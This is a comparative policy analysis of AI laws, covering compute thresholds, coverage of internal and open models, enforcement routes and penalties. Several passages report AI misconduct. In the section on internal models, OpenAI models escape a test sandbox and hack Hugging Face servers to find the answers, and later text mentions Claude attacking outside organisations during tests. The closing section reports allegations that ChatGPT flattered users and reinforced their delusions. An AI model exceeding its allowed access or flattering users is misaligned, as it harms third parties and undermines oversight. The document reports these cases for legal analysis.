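SB 53 and the RAISE Act give the woman whose CV scored 31 no protection as an applicant, even if the employer used a frontier model that treated a hundred thousand other women the same way. Discrimination is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53 because it doesn't physically injure people or destroy property. She could, like any member of the public, report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office, but a biased score doesn't qualify as one.

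The separation between laws on automated decisions and laws on frontier models is deliberate. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the many state laws and proposals on bias and consumer deception. Other rules apply alongside the frontier laws in both states. California has rules on discrimination by hiring software, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools. Keeping the subjects apart lets legislators amend or repeal a law on hiring without touching the one on weapons. But neither kind of law covers some harms. A chatbot that encourages one user to kill himself makes no decision about his job or credit, and one death is far below the threshold of 50.

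### Was Colorado's first law too expensive?

Companies complained about the cost of the 2024 law, and the replacement removed the most expensive duties. Their complaint was reasonable for deployers that buy a finished tool, because an employer that cannot inspect how the tool works would still have had to assess it every year and after each substantial modification.

The 2024 text partly addressed the complaint about cost. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the assessment if they used the tool as intended, did not train it on their own data and passed on the developer's assessment. One assessment could cover several similar systems, an assessment made under another law could count, and developers had to supply the information needed. The law also concerned discrimination that was already illegal, so much of the cost came from checking whether a deployer was breaking existing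 law. Large employers have weak grounds to complain about that, though a firm with 60 employees and a single purchased tool has stronger ones.

Legislators dropped the assessments altogether, when they could have raised the size limit or moved more of the testing to developers. This left a problem that individual rights can't solve. A human reviewer may notice that one applicant deserved an interview, but can't tell from her file that the scorer gives women with career gaps ten points less on average. Finding that requires a comparison across many applicants, which the new law doesn't require anyone to make.

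People can still sue for discrimination, and the new law makes such suits somewhat more useful. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it voids contract clauses that shift a developer's or deployer's liability for its own discriminatory acts, and advise companies to review their vendor contracts at once. A vendor that cannot shift this liability has a reason to test its product for bias, but only if it expects someone to detect the bias and sue.

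When Colorado's 2024 bill passed, Consumer Reports welcomed its provisions for explanations and appeals in *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, but warned that the state would have to enforce it aggressively. The legislature has budgeted $46,190 and the equivalent of 0.4 additional full-time employees for the bill's replacement.

### Are the frontier laws too thin?

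SB 53 and, since its amendment, the RAISE Act can be criticized for requiring too little. The California Legislature's own analysis states that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". A developer must explain how it handles catastrophic risk, but the law sets no maximum level of risk. By contrast, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks, regardless of the commitments in their own policies. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

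Supporters fairly reply that the law turns promises into obligations. Large developers were already publishing safety policies voluntarily, but they could ignore them without legal consequences. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. According to SB 53's findings, the government also needs timely and consistent information about these models, which it was not getting. The law is a sensible first step when nobody is sure what the right standards are. The veto of SB 1047 also suggests that the realistic alternative in California was no law.

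Yet a company that is liable for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. A developer can also loosen its framework after an awkward test result and publish a justification up to 30 days later. The annual review and public comparison between companies will discourage this a little. The incident reports and whistleblower protections are probably worth more than the frameworks, since they can reveal facts that a company would rather keep private.

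Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York copied most of it, which supports that description and spares developers from running two different compliance programmes. But any weakness in California's thresholds or definitions is now in New York's law too.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The companies also complain that fifty states could pass fifty different laws. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

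An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law (pre-emption), but an agency can do so only under powers that Congress has given it. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the president, and it is right about agencies for now because Congress has passed no general AI law that would give one the necessary power. However, Goodwin's account of Colorado's retreat suggests that federal pressure worked there even without legal authority.

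Congress has come closest with a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It would suspend some state AI laws for three years, but a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

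Whether the draft would suspend a state law depends on whether that law regulates a model or its use. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the suspension as covering state laws "related to AI development". SB 53 and the RAISE Act plainly fit that description. Colorado's notice and human review requirements concern an employer's use of a tool, so they would have a good chance of surviving, although the documentation duties on developers might not. The Tech Times headline suggests a wider effect on consumer protection, and companies would certainly argue for that reading.

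Replacing the two states' laws with the federal draft would not obviously be worse for catastrophic risk. Neither state requires outside audits of frontier developers, while the federal draft would require two a year. The value of those audits would depend on what the auditors had to check and whether anyone could act on a bad result. SB 53 already allows for some federal replacement. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California's emergency office may accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict.

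By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the draft or any other general override. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the Democrats' gains in November's midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard with tougher oversight. In Colorado, xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

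## Which models each law covers, with a worked example

The EU, South Korea, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models the heaviest duties apply to, but their thresholds differ, so a developer can have demanding safety duties in the EU for a model that California's and New York's laws don't cover. Brazil's bill and Canada's failed bill don't use compute. The threshold hardly matters to a job applicant, because the laws that protect her depend on what the employer does with the model.

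### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for each token gives a simple formula for training compute:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so a model with a trillion parameters may have only 200 billion active ones. Predicting a token takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

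Three invented models cover the range that matters:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Medium | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Large | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The formula covers only the main training run and leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. California's law and Korea's draft notice count both stages.

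The large model exceeds 10^26 by only 20%. If its developer had stopped at 41 trillion tokens, the model would probably have been almost as capable, but the total would have been 9.84 × 10^25, and the model would have fallen below the Californian and Korean thresholds unless later training made up the difference.

### The three models under each law

In this example, the developer sells access to the model through an API, keeps the parameters secret and earns more than $500 million a year. The last column of the table adds the employer from the earlier example, who builds one of these models into software that scores CVs.

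| Law | Small | Medium | Large | Added when any of them screens applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | The same, plus systemic-risk duties | As for medium | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Brazil's bill 2338 (pending) | Preliminary assessment; more if it finds systemic risk | As for small | As for small | High-risk duties; explanation, contest and human review |
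| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notice and labels | Notice and labels | The same, plus safety duties if two further conditions hold | High-impact duties, mainly for vendors |
| Canada's AIDA, as amended (failed) | Risk assessment and outside check | As for small | As for small | High-impact duties |
| Canada's C-34 and C-36 (pending) | Privacy rules on training data | As for small | As for small | Explanation, at least from some employers |
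| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Safety framework, release report, incident reports | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nothing | Nothing | Much as in California | Nothing |

These laws differ most on the medium model. The EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, so its developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous capabilities and protect it against theft. California and New York require nothing, and Korea requires only what it would require of any text generator. In Brazil, the requirements would depend on the developer's own view of how the model might affect people's rights.

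Once the model screens applicants, the EU's high-risk duties apply regardless of its size, and they would apply equally to a statistical scorer with a millionth of the compute. Brazil, Korea and Canada's failed bill take the same approach, as does Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which has no compute threshold. This is sensible, since a small model can reject someone as unfairly as a large one. But the EU requires developers of the medium and large models to test and document far more, and some of that work might reveal a bias that the employer would otherwise miss.

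### How much compute current models use

The large model was meant to represent the kind of model legislators had in mind when they set the threshold at 10^26 operations, but it may already be larger than many of the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same that day and added that some models used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

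McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimated the company's compute. The best available outside estimates support this. Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of model sizes on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 3 × 10^26 operations under the formula. After Anthropic's statement, he revised his guess in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 operations.

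Both of Nesov's figures are informed guesswork, and he chose the second to fit what Anthropic had said. Still, the revision shows that a careful outsider was wrong by a factor of about four, enough to put the same models on the other side of California's threshold. A regulator without access to the company's records would probably do no better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the jurisdictions it compares rely on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

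Anthropic's statement is still fairly credible, because it goes against the company's commercial interest. McCandlish accepted that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Since June 2026 Anthropic has also recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do.

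Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's larger Fable and Mythos models having used more than 10^26 operations. If one of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. But the law requires release reports and incident reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to produce them for an Opus model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, however capable it was. Anthropic publishes such reports voluntarily, but the law was supposed to remove the need to rely on voluntary reporting.

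In California, New York and Korea, the model-level duties apply only to models above 10^26, whatever anyone discovers about the capabilities of a model below it. In the EU, crossing 10^25 is enough to presume systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. An outdated threshold is therefore a much bigger problem in the first three places.

Better algorithms will make the problem worse. Nesov estimates that techniques from 2026 let a developer reach a given level of capability with about a third of the compute. If that applied to the large model, its developer could build an equally capable one with 4 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under California's law. On the other hand, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold should gradually catch more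 ordinary models as chips get cheaper. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover too many models and still miss some of the most dangerous ones.

### The argument over 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. In October 2026 he argued that a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that compliance costs would fall on smaller developers and give the best-funded laboratories an advantage. He put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

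He has a point about start-ups. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10^25 operations would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which many AI start-ups can raise. But a revenue test like California's would exempt most of them, and Anthropic's recommendation covers only large developers.

His figure of 10^27 looks much less plausible after Anthropic's statement four days later, though it may still be right for some other company's models. If so, two companies are building similarly capable models with amounts of compute that differ more than tenfold, which is an even better reason not to judge a model's danger by its compute alone.

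### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. None of the thresholds depends on whether a model is open, so if both were published, SB 53 would still cover the large model and the EU's systemic-risk duties would still apply to the medium model. This seems right, since the developer of an open model cannot withdraw it if it proves dangerous, and users can train away its safeguards.

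The small model is a harder case. If its licence is free enough, its EU developer needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. An employer who downloads the model to score CVs must still meet a provider's duties under the high-risk rules, but without the documentation that a closed model's developer would have to supply. The employer can inspect the model's billions of parameters, but very few employers could learn anything from them.

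Revenue tests also fit open models badly. A start-up that gives away the large model might earn almost nothing from it, and would then have only the lighter Californian duties, which don't require a safety framework. User counts work no better, because the developer may know how often people downloaded the files but not how many companies run copies. Canada's failed AIDA might not have covered published parameters at all.

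### Models that a later company alters

Suppose another company licenses the medium model and trains it further, mainly on computer code, using 8 × 10^25 operations. The altered model's training then totals 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

In the EU, the second company becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model because it used far more than a third of the original compute. In Korea, the draft notice would give it all the safety duties if the change counts as "substantial" and the other conditions hold. In California, possibly neither company is responsible, even though the altered model is over the threshold. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and the original developer used 2.4 × 10^25 while the second company used 8 × 10^25. A court might avoid this result because the law also counts later training towards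 a model's total, but the literal reading favours both companies.

Small changes are a bigger worry. Training the small model to stop refusing dangerous requests might take only 10^21 operations. That is less than a thousandth of the original total and would trigger none of the compute tests. Canada's failed bill would have covered such a change. The EU's guidelines could be read to cover it, but the Commission would first have to find out about it.

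*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier capabilities without crossing a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, enlarge a trained model, or let a model do much more computing each time it answers. The last is the most awkward for legislators, because a medium model may solve problems in an hour that it could not solve in a minute, and the extra computing does not count as training.

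### Models used only inside the company

Anthropic's disclosure included results for three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that were still unreleased in early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心. So the most capable model in existence may be one that no customer has used, and a law that covers models only from release does not yet apply to it.

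Such models can do harm even when they have no customers. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, apparently to find the test's answers. Only one of the models had been released. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions in about four days, according to an account cited in a later California State Assembly analysis.

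SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), although it is one of the few laws that deal with internal use. McCandlish blames the 10^26 threshold. That may be only part of the explanation, because most of the law's categories of reportable incident also require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and this attack apparently caused none. Lowering the threshold alone might have made no difference. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

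EU law is less clear than it should be about models that are never sold. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they are put on the market. Recital 97 also excludes purely internal uses that don't affect people's rights, but states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. On that basis, the medium and large models would be covered even if their developer never sold them. The developer could reply that a recital cannot override the definition. The Commission's view that a model's life begins with its main training run supports coverage only if the developer intends to sell the model eventually.

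The other laws place fewer duties on developers of unreleased models. Korea's duties fall on businesses that provide AI to others, so a laboratory that doesn't provide its model to anyone else seems to have none. Brazil's bill mostly excludes the period before a system goes on the market or into service. But if a developer uses an unreleased model to write most of its software, a regulator could reasonably treat that real work as putting the model into service.

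The answer changes again if the developer uses its unreleased model to screen its own job applicants. In the EU this is a high-risk use, since the law also covers systems that a developer puts into service for itself. The exclusion for internal processes does not apply because the applicants' rights are affected. In Korea the developer could argue that hiring is internal business. An applicant to an AI company there might therefore have less protection than an applicant to a supermarket that bought a finished tool from a vendor.

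### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Another option is to regulate models by what they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A small model that matched last year's leaders would count, however little compute it took to train. Because the definition includes systems, it could also cover a mid-sized model that became much stronger when given tools and time to reason.

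Under a relative definition like this, as under the EU's, a dangerous model can leave the category once its competitors improve. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) describes the alternative of defining frontier AI by whether a model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. That would keep the model in the category. If the law also covered models that are not general-purpose, this definition would catch more of the specialised models that *Frontier AI Auditing* warns about, which might be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores.

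If a law covers models based on how dangerous they are, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies, but testing is the main thing the law is supposed to require. A developer can know before training how much compute it will use, but it can only forecast the model's benchmark scores. If high scores bring heavy duties, the developer has a reason to choose tests that are unlikely to reveal danger, or to make little effort to draw out the model's full abilities.

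Kaplan discusses *pretraining loss*, a measure between compute and capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the main training run, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure in November 2026, suggesting that laboratories agree not to go beyond certain levels of loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A legal limit would also be meaningless unless companies measured loss on the same text.

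The EU can count a model's users when deciding whether to designate it. This works well for discrimination risks. If ten thousand employers use the small model to screen applicants, its biases matter more than those of a large model that hardly anyone uses. Counting users works badly for weapons risks, because one user may be enough to cause the harm. An internal model has no outside users, and nobody can reliably count the users of an open model.

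Revenue and spending thresholds are easy to check against a company's accounts, and they spare small companies the paperwork. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators raised the revenue threshold during the bill's passage to address opponents' concerns. But a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. Spending on a particular model, the basis of a test New York dropped, is a better measure, though it would also miss models that became cheap to train.

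A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would measure a company's size in several ways to avoid the weaknesses of any single financial test. These include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, $500 million a year in AI research spending or revenue, and training compute above 10^26 operations. A company must also have AI systems above a capability threshold that a new state commission would set, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature. Counting money raised would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which SB 53 largely exempts. But the act would still miss an efficient company that fell below every size threshold.

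*Beyond Training* argues for keeping compute thresholds to identify models that need a closer look, but not as a complete system of regulation. This is probably their best use. A developer that crossed 10^25 would have to notify a regulator and test its model, and the results would determine whether heavier duties followed. A start-up with a harmless model would then face only modest compliance costs, which answers much of Sacks's objection. The law would also need a second trigger, such as matching the leading models on agreed benchmarks, so that efficient developers below the threshold also had to notify the regulator.

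California is still deciding how widely its AI rules should apply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the main decisions in putting SB 53 into practice. Eight days after it was published, the state released recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, with independent testing during training and development as well as after release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testing during development would cover the internal models that most laws leave out. But if the standards apply to every AI company, legislators will need some measure of size or danger to decide how much of that testing a ten-person company must pay for.

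## Who can enforce each law, when, and with what penalties

Most of the AI laws compared here leave enforcement to public authorities. Anyone who wants compensation, or a ruling on their own case, usually has to rely on older law, such as data protection, discrimination or consumer law. Brazil's bill is the main exception, because it would let people go to court to enforce the rights it grants.

In one example, the applicant whose CV scored 31 suspects that the software treated her unfairly. She can go to court, but she has almost no evidence. In another, an engineer at the company that made the underlying model believes that managers skipped some of its safety tests before release. The engineer has evidence but can usually only pass it to an authority.

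### The rejected applicant

In the EU, a rejected job applicant's best first step is to ask the employer for her personal data under the GDPR. The employer normally has a month to reply, and the reply should include her score. If software alone rejected her, she can also ask about the logic behind the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 case about a customer refused a phone contract worth €10 a month, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

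If the reply is evasive, she can complain to the data-protection authority for free. She can also sue for compensation, but she must prove that a breach of the GDPR caused her some damage, which can include distress.

A complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act requires less proof. The complainant needs only "grounds to consider" that someone has broken the Act, as quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. But such a complaint will be of little use against a hiring tool until December 2027.

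Which authority handles a complaint depends on who made the software. The July 2026 amendment put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI used by police and courts, but hiring does not appear to be one of them. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* counts LinkedIn among the platforms and notes that the AI Office's exclusive role covers only providers. An applicant rejected through a tool that LinkedIn built might therefore have to complain to the AI Office about LinkedIn and to a national authority about the employer. In the running example, the employer built its own tool on another company's model, so the national authority would handle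 the whole complaint.

That authority may not be ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Once it is ready, the authority can demand the tool's documentation and logs. The applicant has no such power, and the authority does not have to show her what it obtains.

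Discrimination law gives her a claim of her own and eases the burden of proof. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it, but those facts are hard to find. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview, had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else. A court could, however, count the company's refusal to disclose anything against it. A single score of 31 is very weak evidence. Comparing the scores of men and women with similar records could provide strong evidence, but only the employer holds those scores.

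Under Article 6 of Brazil's 2023 AI bill, a job applicant could take her complaint to a regulator or a court, alone or with others (translated in Brazil Federal Senate, *Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*, 2023). According to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), the data-protection authority would coordinate the sector regulators and supervise activities that have no regulator of their own. Recruitment has no regulator, so her complaint would probably go to the data-protection authority, while a complaint about a loan would go to the central bank.

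In Korea, she can report the vendor to the ministry, but Shin & Kim say the ministry will investigate during the grace period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations that become a serious social issue. One rejection almost certainly would not qualify, though a scandal involving thousands of applicants might.

Canada's privacy commissioner can investigate some employers under current law but cannot fine them. From January 2027, people in Colorado will be able to complain to the state attorney general.

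American job applicants can already sue under older discrimination laws. Derek Mobley, who says that employers using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday in 2023. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Claimants in American courts can also demand relevant records from the other side before trial, which may help applicants like Mobley more than a right to an explanation would.

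### The engineer

The engineer's complaint concerns the model, so in the EU it goes to the AI Office, which has three channels for complaints. The general channel does not accept complaints about model developers' duties. A second accepts them only from companies that build products on the model. Such a company must give its name, and PPC Land points out that the developer can gain access to the file. An employer that depends on the model every day would consider these risks carefully before using this channel.

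The third is a whistleblower tool for insiders. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among those who may use it, anonymously if they wish. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask them further questions without learning their names. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. That protection works through member states' national laws, so it may be of little use to someone employed outside the EU, such as in San Francisco.

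The engineer doesn't have to prove anything. The AI Office must establish the breach, and it can proceed in steps:

1. It formally asks the developer for documents, such as the test results.
2. If these don't settle the matter, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this can include access to source code.
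3. It can require the developer to comply or reduce the risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can impose a fine, but only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's side.

If nobody ran a test, there are no results to inspect, so the engineer helps mainly by telling the AI Office what to ask for. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, as well as for the original breach. A manager who invented test results would therefore take a much greater risk than one who only skipped the test.

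In California, the case would depend on the developer's published framework. If the framework promised a particular test before every release, the engineer's account would be strong evidence for the attorney general. If it promised only "appropriate evaluation", managers could argue that they had judged the test unnecessary. The engineer can sue for retaliation if the company dismisses her for reporting a danger that the law covers, but not over the missing test.

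New York's law does not give her a similar claim for retaliation. In Korea, the ministry would first have to accept that the model counts as high-performance AI. Neither Canada nor Brazil has a law in force that requires the tests.

### Fines and starting dates

| Law | Main enforcer | Enforceable from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | 2 August 2026; two newest bans from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
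| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | The same | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| GDPR | Data-protection authorities | May 2018 | €20 million or 4% |
| Brazil's bill 2338 | Data-protection authority and sector regulators | Not in force | R$50 million per violation, and no more than 2% of Brazilian revenue |
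| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT | Late January 2027 at the earliest, except in serious cases | 30 million won |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a large company, the maximum EU fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists a lower tier, €7.5 million or 1%, for misleading a national authority. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the AI Office also gained powers in July to inspect premises and charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, PPC Land reports.

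For a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $900 million, while California's maximum for one violation would equal about eighteen minutes of revenue. A California court could find several violations, and bad publicity might cost the company more than the penalty, but California's fine alone would hardly affect when the company released a model.

Korea's fines are smaller still, and not every violation leads directly to one. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry can fine a company directly for failing to give users notice or to appoint a local representative. If the company neglects its duties for high-impact AI, the ministry first orders it to comply and can fine it only if it ignores the order. A vendor could therefore wait for an order before carrying out those duties.

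Colorado's first AI law treated violations as deceptive trade practices, which carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, and its replacement probably does the same. In Canada, the commission that would enforce the chatbot bill, C-34, may take 18 months or more to set up. The privacy bill would give an existing regulator power over fines (10 million Canadian dollars, according to Rijo's headline).

### The AI Office's first four months

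The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, covering security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their heavier duties, Mätzler reports.

The Commission also had specific incidents to investigate: OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and attacks by Anthropic's Claude on three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers this threat new in connection with actual incidents. In October the Commission asked both companies for details. According to Uuk, it asked further questions in November about how many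 incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. By 6 December it had not announced a fine or ordered any model off the market.

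The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Euronews raised this possibility in October. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could still show that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. The engineer's case would be simpler, because the company released her model to the public and the duty to evaluate it clearly applied.

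### Claims for compensation

None of these fines goes to the people harmed, but the EU has rewritten its rules on compensation for defective products. Member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker is liable for a defect even if it took care to avoid one.

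Under the directive, a claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but if her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The engineer's account of a skipped test could therefore help an injured person win a case, even if the AI Office never fined the company.

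The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or a lost job offer, so it doesn't help the rejected applicant. It is much better suited to a claim by a chatbot user's family. If a general-purpose model is a defective component of someone else's chatbot, both the model's developer and the chatbot's maker can be liable.

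The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the applicant more. It covered claims based on fault, including some discrimination claims. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses had reasonably complained about facing two new liability laws together with the AI Act, but the one that was adopted doesn't cover the applicant's kind of harm.

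The EU's directive on representative actions also lets approved organisations, such as consumer groups, sue on behalf of consumers over breaches of listed laws, which now include the AI Act. They can get a court order stopping a breach without proving intent, negligence or actual loss. In principle, a consumer group could use the engineer's evidence to ask a court to stop a developer from selling an untested model, though it would have to show that the breach might harm consumers. This would probably not work for the applicant, because a job seeker is unlikely to count as a consumer, but the GDPR separately allows non-profit groups to represent her.

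Brazil's 2023 bill would have made companies strictly liable for damage from high-risk systems. For other systems, courts would have presumed the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise. The Senate text mostly relies on existing consumer and civil law instead, but it requires judges to shift the burden of proof to the company when the system's workings make proof excessively difficult for the victim. A job applicant challenging an opaque CV-scoring system could benefit from this rule without first having to show that the system was high-risk.

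### The suits over ChatGPT

The largest public cases so far about harm to individual users of a general-purpose chatbot rely on state consumer protection laws rather than any of these AI laws. On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight separate state courts. They accuse it of breaking those laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026).

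The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that Florida sued in June and British Columbia in September, and that OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. California has brought a different kind of case over the break-in at Hugging Face.

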